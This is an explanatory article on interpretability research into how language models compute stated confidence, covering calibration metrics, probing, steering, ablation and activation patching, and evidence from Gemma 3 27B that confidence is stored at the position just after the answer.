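# Is a language model's stated confidence computed in a separate step? What internal activations show

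## How a model comes to state a confidence, and what a separate stage could mean

Verbal confidence is a language model's statement, when asked, of how likely its answer is to be correct, such as "90%" or "almost certain". Developers rely on these statements because most commercial systems do not expose their internal probabilities. They can use a stated figure to determine whether software accepts an answer, passes the question to a stronger model or calls in a person. Researchers still knew little about how a model arrives at the figure when Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied the question in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

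When asked how confident it is in an answer, a model could simply produce the kind of text that usually follows such a question. Or some part of the network could evaluate the answer, and the stated confidence could express the result. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers examine activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2026 and comes from open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) with 3 to 31 billion parameters.

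### How text passes through the network

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network over the text so far, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. A three-token answer takes three passes, and a confidence rating after it takes more passes.

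Within a pass, every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. At the bottom of the network this vector represents little more than the token itself. A stack of layers then modifies it; Gemma 3 27B, the Google model on which Kumaran and colleagues did most of their experiments, has 62 of them. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms what the position already holds. Both add their output to the stream and leave the rest of it in place:

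$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x,\ \text{earlier positions}), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Because layers add to the stream, an early layer can leave information in the vector that only a much later layer uses. The paper *Talking Heads* traced channels in which one layer writes a feature into a small part of the stream and a later layer reads it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score (a logit) per possible token, and these scores become the next-token probabilities.

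Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. For every position, each layer computes a key, which is used for matching, and a value, which contains the content that later positions can use. To update a later position, the layer computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys and adds a weighted mixture of the corresponding values to that position's stream. Later tokens cannot change the keys and values at earlier positions, so the software stores them and reuses them for each new token.

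All later positions can therefore use the work done at one position, but only in layers above the one that produced it. A position's output from layer 25 can reach a later position at layer 26 at the earliest. Information moves forward through the text and upward through the layers, so researchers can look for that ordering.

The same property means that if the preceding text is identical, the vectors at a position are identical whether the model produced that text or received it in a prompt. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this to justify pasting a model's earlier answer into a new prompt and studying the vectors there. In their main experiment, the preceding text did differ somewhat, because the original prompt opened with the confidence instructions and the new one placed them after the answer. Strictly speaking, they measured a model reading its own answer back, before the text had mentioned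 a rating.

### One question, token by token

Kumaran and colleagues illustrate one of their prompts with the question "What is the name for a hare's nest?" The correct answer is "form", treated here as a single token for convenience. Suppose the prompt contains the question, "Answer:", the answer, a newline, a request for a rating, and "Confidence:", in that order.

| Position | What its final-layer vector yields | Name |
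|---|---|---|
| Colon after "Answer" | The answer token, "form" | |
| "form" | The end of the answer | Last answer token |
| Newline after "form" | A next-token prediction that goes unused | Post-answer position |
| Words of the rating request | Further unused predictions | |
| Colon after "Confidence" | The first token of the rating | Report position |

The newline is the unusual entry because the prompt already fixes what follows it. Its next-token prediction therefore has no effect, and whatever the layers compute there can influence the rating only through the stored keys and values. Its vector also cannot depend on the rating request, which comes later in the text. If the newline of such a prompt holds an evaluation of "form", the network made that evaluation without a request for one.

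The final-layer vector at the report position yields the rating, or its first token. The main prompt in the Gemma experiments offers ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Each is worded to begin with a different token, so the first token determines the choice. A number such as 95 can take two passes, and the 5 then depends partly on the 9.

The colon after "Answer" also gives researchers a second measure of confidence, one that the model does not state. Suppose the network assigned "form" a probability of 0.8. The answer log-probability is the logarithm of that figure, about −0.22; a token with probability 1 would score 0, and less likely tokens score further below. For an answer of *n* tokens researchers often take the average, so that long answers incur no penalty for their length:

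$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid \text{all text before } t_i)$$

This score measures how strongly the network favoured a particular wording, not whether the answer is true. If a model splits its probability between "form" and "a form", each answer gets a lower score, even though both are right.

When a model chooses a token, only the token is added to the text, not its probability. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, suggest that this may be why stated certainty was a poorer guide to correctness than token probabilities in the four models they tested, including Llama 2 and an early ChatGPT. Some of the information behind the probability is still available, however, because the keys and values stored at the colon are computed from the same vectors that led to "form". Later positions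 can in principle use everything there except what the last layer added.

### Separate in time, in place or in function

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) put factual questions to two models of about 3 billion parameters each, then asked in a second turn for a confidence score from 0 to 99. They write that asking in two steps "isolates confidence verbalization as a distinct stage of computation", and they trace the score in the activations of the second step. The description fits their procedure, but as a claim about the network it could mean three different things.

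A separate stage could mean a separate forward pass. A model emits one token per pass, so the rating always comes from a later pass than the answer, even when the model writes "form, 90%" in a single reply. This sense of "separate" tells us very little, because every token in a reply would then have its own stage. The later pass might evaluate the answer from scratch or use an evaluation already stored at an earlier position, and the order of the passes doesn't show which.

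A stronger claim is that the model computes its confidence in a separate place. The model produces the answer "form" from the vector at the first colon, but it might compute its confidence at another position, such as the newline, and in a particular range of layers. Researchers test this by changing the activations at one position and layer and checking whether the rating changes.

In the strongest sense, a separate stage has its own function, meaning that the computation behind the rating carries information that the answering process does not. If the newline's vector held a copy of the probability of "form" and nothing else relevant to confidence, the rating would have a separate location but not a separate function, and it could never mark a high-probability answer as doubtful. Decision neuroscience has a related distinction between first-order accounts, which treat confidence as a readout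 of the signal that made the choice, and second-order accounts, which treat it as a partly independent evaluation.

A separate function doesn't need its own location either. The vector at "form" helps to represent the answer and may also hold an evaluation of it. Kumaran and colleagues concentrated on the newline because an intervention at the last answer token that changes the rating might have changed the confidence signal or only the content of the answer.

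### Worked out on request, or stored earlier

There are two competing accounts of when the model evaluates its answer. In the just-in-time account, the model computes its confidence only at the report position, after the request for a rating has appeared, by attending back to the question and the answer. In the cached retrieval account, it computes its confidence at or near the end of the answer, stores the result there, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

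Both accounts are compatible with any rating the model might give, but they make different predictions about interventions. Suppose a researcher shifts the newline's vector in a direction associated with high confidence. Under the just-in-time account, the rating should not change, because the newline may hold information about the answer but has no dedicated confidence signal to shift. Under the cached account, the rating should change, and interventions at the newline should take effect in earlier layers than interventions at the report position, because the signal has to exist at the newline before a later position can use it. Shifting the vector at the report position should change the rating under either account, so that result would not favor one over the other.

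Blocking attention provides another test. If the model computes its confidence just in time, blocking attention from the report position to the question and answer tokens removes the inputs to that computation and should disrupt the rating. If the confidence was cached at the newline, the rating should remain intact as long as information from the newline can still reach the report position. In the ten-class prompt, more than a hundred tokens sit between the newline and the final colon, and any of them could relay the stored signal. Blocking only the direct link from the report position to the newline might therefore have no effect, even if the confidence was cached.

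Predicting the rating from the newline's activations would not be enough to rule out the just-in-time account. That account allows information about the answer to be present there, and a classifier might use it to guess the rating well even if the network never does. The accounts are also not mutually exclusive, since a network could store a rough evaluation and revise it when asked. Kumaran and colleagues allow for several overlapping mechanisms.

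*CALIBER* (2026), which deals with confidence stated before and after reasoning, makes the general point that the position of a rating determines what information it can depend on. Many everyday prompts ask for an answer and a confidence together, so the request comes before the newline, and an evaluation found there could be a response to that request.

### Calibration and discrimination

To judge whether stated confidence is any good, researchers ask two questions that are easy to run together. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct: of the answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in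 its bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Discrimination is the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for random ratings and 1 for a perfect ranking.

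Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get six right. Model A gives every answer 60%. Its ECE is zero because its average confidence equals its accuracy, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it rates right and wrong answers the same. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a constant rating of this kind to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination. Model B gives its six right answers 95% and its four wrong answers 90%. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but it is poorly calibrated. Its average confidence is 93% and its accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is 0.33 if all ten ratings share a bin.

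If 90% and 95% fall into different bins, Model B's ECE rises to 0.39, although the model has not changed. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*, partly because ECE is sensitive to binning. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.24 and Model B about 0.33.

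Real models can also be better on one of the two properties and worse on the other, though the contrast is less extreme. On trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B was better calibrated than the larger Gemma 3 27B (an ECE of 0.06 against 0.12) but worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.71).

Discrimination is more informative than calibration for a question about mechanism. Relabelling 95% as "right" and 90% as "wrong" can fix Model B's outputs, but no relabelling can fix Model A's, because its ratings contain no information about individual answers.

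### How reliable stated confidence is now

Early findings were fairly hopeful. Work by Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 helped show that models can express calibrated confidence under suitable prompting, according to ffrench-Constant and colleagues. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Tian and colleagues reported that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than the model's own probabilities, though still too high under naive prompting.

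Recent results vary widely by model and task. *ConfidenceBench* tested 15 commercial models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer who took the test (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% every time. In a small medical pilot, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), AUROC ranged from 0.644 for gpt-5-nano to 0.919 for gpt-5.

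Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions. On the leaderboard of Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, calibration errors in August 2025 ranged from 34 to 89 percentage points, and no model got much more than a quarter of the questions right. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open geometry conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. Its average forecast over the 87 usable problems was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714, though that figure rests on only nine successes. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so it had no finished answer to base them on.

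Models generally give better confidence ratings when the answer is already in the text. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared ratings given before and after solving, and found the later ones better in most domains. In mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.791. The gain was modest for factual recall, the kind of question used in most of the work on activations.

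The problem persists in newer models. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found inflated confidence in a batch of models from June 2026 and an improvement in the leading models released a month later. But in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a narrow test of guessing an author's age, stated confidence had almost no relation to correctness. The correlation was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5, close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was slightly more confident when wrong.

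Small open-weight models, whose internals researchers can most easily study, tend to be worse calibrated. Wang and colleagues sampled ratings from three reasoning models with at most 8 billion parameters and found that fewer than 5% fell below one half. Wrong answers received high ratings along with right ones. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a difficult ten-option exam. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 60 to 78 percentage points, and exceeded the confidence implied by the models' token probabilities by 25 to 60 points. On easier benchmarks, the ratings were often as well calibrated as the token probabilities, or better.

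A model can rate its confidence poorly even when its activations contain information about whether its answer is right. Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B a thousand trivia questions. The model gave a rating at the top of its scale 97.7% of the time, and the AUROC of its ratings was 0.554, barely above chance. Cacioli then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's activations whether each answer was right. Using activations from a middle layer at the last answer token, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.837.

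## Experimental ways to separate answering from rating

Cacioli's result shows that information about correctness can be present in the activations without affecting the rating. To find out what the rating does depend on, researchers control which text is in the model's context when it gives the rating, and they measure or alter the activations that produce it.

### Prompt designs

| Design | What the model has read when it gives the rating | What the design guarantees | What it leaves open |
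|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then rating, in one reply | The request, then its own answer | The request came before the answer | Whether the request changed how the network processed the answer |
| Rating, then answer, in one reply | The question and the request | The rating cannot draw on the written answer | Whether the network already represents a likely answer |
| Two-step elicitation | Its own answer, then the request | The request had no influence on the answer | When the evaluation happened |
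| Earlier answer pasted into a new prompt | New instructions, the answer, the request | The wording of the answer is the model's own | Whether the activations match those of the original run |
| Rating without answering | The question and an instruction not to answer | There is no written answer to evaluate | Whether the network works out an answer anyway |
| Substituted answer | An answer the model did not give, then the request | Any change in the rating comes from the new answer text | Which property of that text matters |

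Asking for an answer and a rating in one reply is closest to everyday use, but the order of the two matters a great deal. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) uses a joint prompt that asks for the rating before the solution, so the rating is a forecast rather than an evaluation of a written solution. The paper compares this prompt with one that asks only for a solution and one that asks for a rating and forbids solving the problem. In all three conditions, it mainly analyses activations from the last token of the prompt, when the model has read the instructions but written nothing. The results from the joint prompt therefore may not hold for prompts in which the rating comes last.

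Even if a model is made to rate its confidence without writing an answer, the network may still compute one. If the question asks for the name of a hare's nest, for example, the activation vector at the end of the question can already favour "form", and a rating given at that point could depend on how strongly it does so.

In two-step elicitation, the prompt asks for a rating only after the model has answered. A few marker tokens separate the two turns, but they pass through the same layers as any other token, and the second turn can still use computation from the first. A two-turn prompt therefore does not show that the network computes the answer and the rating separately. The design does let Zhao and colleagues study a well-defined computation, the single forward pass that produces the first token of the rating.

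Pasting an answer into a new prompt reproduces the original activations only if every preceding token is the same, so one extra sentence at the top can change them. Kumaran and colleagues used two prompts, and only the first opened with the confidence instructions. The ratings from the two runs correlated at 0.63, so one set accounts for about 40% of the variance in the other. Some of that disagreement may come from the changed position of the request, so the correlation does not measure how far the activations moved. An exact replay would keep the original prompt and add the request after the answer.

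Researchers can replace the answer a model rates while keeping the rest of the conversation fixed. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, replace a model's wrong answer with the correct one. The replacement also differs from the original in wording, often in length, and in whether the model would have produced it. Researchers therefore have to try other substitutions before they can attribute a change in the rating to correctness or to any other single difference.

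### Linear probes

To build a probe, researchers run the network on many questions, save the vector at one position and layer each time, and record the property of interest, such as the rating. They fit the probe on some of the questions and test it on the others. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the vector's entries:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot r + b$$

Here *r* is the residual-stream vector, *w* holds the weights and *b* is a constant. Since *r* has thousands of entries, the weights could easily fit accidents of the training questions. Ridge regression reduces this risk by penalising large weights:

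$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i \left(y_i - w \cdot r_i - b\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the answer is right, a logistic function turns the weighted sum into a probability. Researchers usually report AUROC for these probes. For probes that predict ratings, they report *R*², the share of variance in the ratings that the probe predicts on questions it was not fitted to.

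What a probe can show depends on what it is trained to predict. Kumaran and colleagues used 3,000 trivia questions to fit one probe for the rating and another for the correctness of the answer. Miao and Ungar also had their models answer each question 50 times and used the share of correct attempts as a target. A probe trained on that share estimates how reliably the model can answer a question, not whether a particular answer is right.

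Probes can also test whether activations predict the rating better than the probability of the answer does. Kumaran and colleagues fit one regression on summaries of the answer log-probability and another on those summaries together with the activations. The gain is the variance that only the activations explain:

$$R^2_{\text{unique}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

If the summaries alone gave 0.10 and the summaries and activations together gave 0.40, the activations would add 0.30. The subtraction removes only what a linear regression can extract from the chosen summaries, so part of the 0.30 could still come from a nonlinear relationship between probability and rating.

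A probe that succeeds shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the property. Some of the credit may belong to the probe, which can learn arbitrary associations if it is flexible enough. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels for comparison. The selectivity of the probe is then

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

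A probe with 80% accuracy on the real task and 55% on the control has a selectivity of 25 points. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the activations really encode the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe. The score fell substantially when the activations came from a network with random parameters, so it depends partly on the representation. This makes differences in selectivity harder to interpret than the formula suggests.

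The more serious difficulty for research on confidence is that probes can detect information the network does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) built synthetic tasks in which a property was irrelevant, and probes still extracted it with high accuracy. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes often recovered a concept's category from Qwen3 14B, but the directions they found had only weak control over the model's word predictions. Kumaran and colleagues could also decode the rating at positions where steering had no effect on it.

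Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, since a network cannot use information it lacks. But a linear probe may miss information that the network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for image patches containing objects influenced the final count, although probes could read the count from them only weakly. In the last layer, the probes did well, but changing those vectors had no effect. One plausible explanation is that each patch held only local information, which attention later combined into a total. A probe that reads a single token could similarly miss an evaluation spread over several answer tokens.

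One way to check whether a network uses what a probe has found is to delete it. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a method by Elazar and colleagues, who located the directions that carry a property, removed them, and measured the change in the model's performance. For a single direction *u* of length 1, the removal is

$$r' = r - (u \cdot r)\,u$$

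Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke a true-or-false probe down into smaller features and showed that the features best aligned with the probe did not necessarily drive the model's behaviour. Probe directions are also not unique. If two entries of the activation vector always have nearly the same value, one probe could put all its weight on the first and another could put all its weight on the second. Their weight vectors would be at right angles, but the probes would make nearly the same predictions. Miao and Ungar acknowledge this problem when they compare the directions for accuracy and stated confidence, and they also compare ten-dimensional subspaces for each.

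### Steering

Steering changes the activations during a run and leaves the text alone. Researchers first average the vectors from a set *H* of high-confidence examples and a set *L* of low-confidence ones. They take the difference as a direction and add a multiple of it at a chosen position and layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} r_i - \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i \in L} r_i, \qquad r' = r + \alpha v$$

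A positive α should raise the rating and a negative one lower it.

The examples in *H* and *L* determine what the direction means. Kumaran and colleagues used 25 answers rated "Almost certain" and 25 rated "No chance". All 50 were correct, so the direction could not separate right answers from wrong ones, though it could still separate easy questions from hard ones. Miao and Ungar avoided that confound by comparing high and low ratings of the same question, which they obtained by adding eleven different framings to the prompt. But the high and low ratings then came from different framings, so the direction may partly represent an instruction to sound confident.

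Successful steering shows that the direction can change the rating from that site, but not that the network normally uses the direction to set the rating. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show a similar problem with interventions on part of a vector. A direction can be the sum of two unrelated directions, one that varies with the property being studied but does not affect later layers, and another that affects later layers but does not normally vary with the property. Intervening along the sum changes the output in the expected way, even though the model's ordinary computation does not connect the two.

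A null result means only that the tested direction had no effect at the tested site and strength. The network might represent confidence there along another direction, or the added vector might have been too small. But a large vector can produce activations that never occur naturally and disrupt the model in ways unrelated to confidence. Studies differ widely in the strength they use. Kumaran and colleagues added vectors 6% or 15% as long as the activation, while Miao and Ungar's main tests went up to 75%.

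Kumaran and colleagues checked for unnatural activations by comparing the steered vectors with the ordinary variation between questions, and concluded that their interventions stayed within that variation. Their figures support this for the weaker steering, but the stronger steering gave cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.995, below the natural range of roughly 0.997 to 1. Steering at the neighbouring token moved the activations by a similar amount but had no effect, which is better evidence against general disruption.

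### Mean ablation

Steering can show that a site is able to affect the rating, while ablation tests whether the model needs what is there. In mean ablation, researchers replace the vector at one site with an average over *N* other examples:

$$r' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

Replacing an activation with its average over a set of examples keeps what the examples have in common and removes what is particular to the current question. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider this slightly more principled than inserting zeros, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Kumaran and colleagues averaged activations over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence examples and counted how often the replacement changed the first token of the rating.

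If the rating changes, it normally depends on question-specific information at that site. It is less clear what the average does to the network. Kumaran and colleagues argue that it carries no usable signal, and that the mean of high and low confidence is not a representation of medium confidence. That is hard to reconcile with the premise of steering, which treats confidence as a position along a direction. The average of a balanced set lies near the middle of any such direction, and later layers might produce a middling rating from it. The rating would still depend on the site, but the intervention would have replaced the true value with a false one rather than just removing it.

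When ablation has no effect, the information may have reached the rating by another route. Kumaran and colleagues found no effect from ablating the post-answer position in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and suggest that copies of the information in the written reasoning were enough to produce the rating. Networks also sometimes compensate for damage. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components made up about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed, so its measured effect was less than a third of its real contribution.

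### Corrupt-and-restore patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. In its corrupt-and-restore form, researchers damage the input and then test whether a single restored vector can bring back the original behaviour. The procedure takes three runs, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the normal prompt, and researchers save its activations.
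2. In the corrupted run, the model processes a damaged version, for example one with the answer tokens scrambled.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the damaged version again, but at one position and layer researchers insert the vector saved from the clean run.

Suppose the model rates "form" as "Highly likely" in the clean run. Kumaran and colleagues convert each class to the midpoint of its range, which is 0.85 in this case. With the answer corrupted, the rating drops to "No chance", or 0.05. Restoring the vector at the newline raises it to "Chances are slight", or 0.25. The recovery is the share of the lost confidence that came back:

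$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\% = \frac{0.25 - 0.05}{0.85 - 0.05} \times 100\% = 25\%$$

An average recovery of 25% over many questions does not show that the newline holds a quarter of the confidence signal. Every other position still carries the effects of the corrupted answer, which may lower the rating. The average could also mean that a quarter of the ratings recovered fully and the rest not at all.

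The denominator matters too, because a small numerator can mean either that the site contributes little or that the corruption did little damage. Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, report only the numerator, measured as the probability of the expected word.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring a site tests whether it is sufficient, that damaging it tests whether it is necessary, and that neither result implies the other. For example, if a high rating requires a favourable signal from both the newline and the last answer token, damaging either one lowers the rating, but restoring only one does not raise it. If a signal from either token is enough, restoring one raises the rating, but damaging only one does not lower it. Failure to restore the rating therefore does not show that a site is irrelevant, because it may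 depend on another site that is still corrupted.

Restoring a saved vector at a late layer can succeed trivially, because the vector already contains the results of all the clean computation below it. At the last layer of the report position, restoring it always brings back the original prediction, since only the final matrix comes after it. Recovery at an earlier position or layer is much more informative.

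Results also depend on how researchers damage the input. Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise with swapping in a similar term, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise made the most important layers look two to five times as important as swapping did. They suspect that noise creates inputs unlike ordinary text and breaks the model's normal mechanisms. Kumaran and colleagues replace the initial vectors of the answer tokens with averages, which also correspond to no real answer. Patching traces whatever differs between the two runs, so restored newline activations might carry the information that there is a sensible answer, or what the answer is, as well as an evaluation of it. Zhao and colleagues substitute real answers partly to avoid such artefacts.

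The choice of measure can change the result as well. A rating that moves from one class to the next hides any change too small to cross the boundary. Probabilities exaggerate some changes and conceal others: Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They and Zhang and Nanda prefer a difference between logits. With ten confidence classes, Kumaran and colleagues use the logit of the class chosen in the clean run minus the average of the other nine:

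$$\Delta = z_{\text{chosen}} - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k \neq \text{chosen}} z_k$$

This measure picks up small changes, but general damage that makes all ten classes about equally likely also shrinks the difference. Researchers should therefore check the individual logits too.

Patching every component separately takes a great many runs. Zhao and colleagues' map of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has 527,743 connections. They estimate the effect of each one from the difference between its clean and corrupted activations and the slope of the measure *M*:

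$$\text{estimated effect} \approx \left(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

They average the slope over five points between the two runs, because the slope at a single point can be close to zero even for an important component. The scores are still approximations, and some high-scoring components of a Llama model had no effect when Zhao and colleagues ablated them one at a time.

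### Swaps between trials

Restoring a vector from the same question brings back the content of the answer along with any evaluation of it. A swap reduces this ambiguity by taking the vector from a different question. The recipient keeps its own question and answer, but at one position and layer it receives the donor's vector:

$$r_{\text{recipient}} \leftarrow r_{\text{donor}}$$

Inserting any vector from another question may disturb the model, so the useful comparison is between high-rated and low-rated donors. Suppose a set of answers has an average rating of 0.85, which falls to 0.80 with high-rated donors and 0.60 with low-rated donors. The 0.05 drop reflects the disturbance, while the further 0.20 drop with low-rated donors depends on the donor's rating. Kumaran and colleagues also run the reverse comparison on low-rated recipients, whose ratings should rise when the donor's rating was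 high.

A positive result shows that the transplanted vector carries something that differs between high- and low-rated examples and affects the rating of an unrelated answer. This may not be an already computed rating, because highly rated answers also tend to be right more often and may come from more familiar topics. Kumaran and colleagues matched donors to recipients by the length of the question and answer, which rules out length as an explanation but not familiarity. They also drew their 400 recipients from only 221 low-rated examples, reusing some, so those trials were not all independent.

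A swap can fail because the site carries no relevant signal, or because the recipient's own question and answer outweigh the donor's vector. It can also fail in only one direction. If nearly all ratings are already close to the top of the scale, a high-confidence donor can't raise them much.

### Attention blocking

The methods above change what a position contains, while attention blocking changes which positions can read it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced the version that Kumaran and colleagues adapted. The weight that position *i* gives to position *j* comes from the query *q*, the key *k* and the length *d* of these vectors:

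$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

The mask *M* is normally 0 for the current and earlier positions and −∞ for later ones, so a token cannot read what follows it. To block a connection, researchers set its entry to −∞ as well, which makes the attention weight zero. They usually do this in a window of several adjacent layers, then move the window up the network.

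Geva and colleagues used this method to trace how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by". When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's original completion fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. This order suggested that the last position first receives information about the relation, here ownership, and then about the subject. Researchers studying confidence look for a similar order, with information moving from the answer to the newline and then to the report position.

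If blocking an attention connection changes the rating, information was probably moving along it in the blocked layers. But the remaining attention weights still add up to 1, so other positions gain the weight that the blocked one loses, and this shift may cause part of the change. Blocking a neighbouring token for comparison helps show how much the procedure itself disrupts the rating.

A null result is weaker evidence because, as Geva and colleagues point out, the information may have moved at an earlier layer, before the block began. Blocking at every layer rules this out, but the information could still pass through the tokens in between. A stricter test prevents all later positions from attending to the source. This also rules out indirect routes through those tokens, but it no longer shows which position would have used the information.

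## Evidence that confidence is stored just after the answer

Most of the evidence for the cached retrieval account comes from one set of experiments, which Kumaran and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They gave Gemma 3 27B short factual questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had it rate its confidence in each answer using the ten verbal classes. Gemma answered 77.4% of 7,858 questions correctly. Its ratings skewed high, but it used the low classes often enough to compare high and low ratings.

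The prompt required Gemma to give the rating without any reasoning or explanation first. If Gemma had written about its uncertainty before the rating, it could have based the rating on that text. Without that text, the information that determines the rating has to reach the report position through activations, which researchers can intervene on.

### Where interventions change the rating

Kumaran and colleagues first steered the model's activations at one position and one layer at a time. For each combination they used 200 questions, half with ratings in the top three classes and half with ratings in the bottom three. The average rating without steering was 0.55, which left room for it to rise or fall. Adding the high-confidence direction at the newline after the answer raised the ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. This effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the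 report position worked best at layers 30 to 35. The effect at the newline counts against the just-in-time account, which predicted no effect there.

Steering had no effect at the token right after the newline, at a colon later in the rating instructions, or at the first token of the answer. It also had no effect at the colon before the answer, although the model produces the answer's first token from that colon's vector. It did have an effect at the last answer token, a token that Kumaran and colleagues left out of the restoration, ablation and swap tests. They also checked whether the direction might only capture hedging words such as "maybe" or "probably" by screening the answers with GPT-4o-mini, which found none.

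In the corrupt-and-restore test, Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the answer tokens in 200 highly rated answers. This changed the first token of every rating, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the newline's original vector at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence. Restoring the next token's vector at the same layer recovered −1.4%, effectively nothing. The corruption had moved the two vectors by similar amounts, so the size of the change does not explain the difference.

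A recovery of 24.3% is modest, but it comes from restoring a single position, the newline, at a single layer while the answer stays scrambled. Kumaran and colleagues expect full recovery only from restoring the whole distributed circuit.

The researchers ran mean ablation on 400 questions for each position and layer, and it partially disrupted the ratings. At the newline, the disruption peaked at layer 25. They suggest that the disruption was only partial because the vectors at other layers may still have carried the information, or other pathways may have compensated.

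| Intervention | Newline after the answer | Report position | Token after the newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Strongest at layers 21–25 | Strongest at layers 30–35 | No effect |
| Corrupt and restore | Partial recovery, peak at layer 25 | Near-complete recovery, rising sharply after layer 30 | No recovery |
| Mean ablation | Partial disruption, peak at layer 25 | Partial disruption, rising after layer 30 | No effect |
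| Swap between questions | Ratings shift towards the donor's, peak at layer 26 | Same pattern at later layers | No effect |

The layers are largely consistent across the four interventions. Their order alone is weak evidence for a stored evaluation, because any information about the answer that passes through the newline must be there before it reaches the report position. The contrast with the next token is stronger evidence, since probes could also decode the rating at that token.

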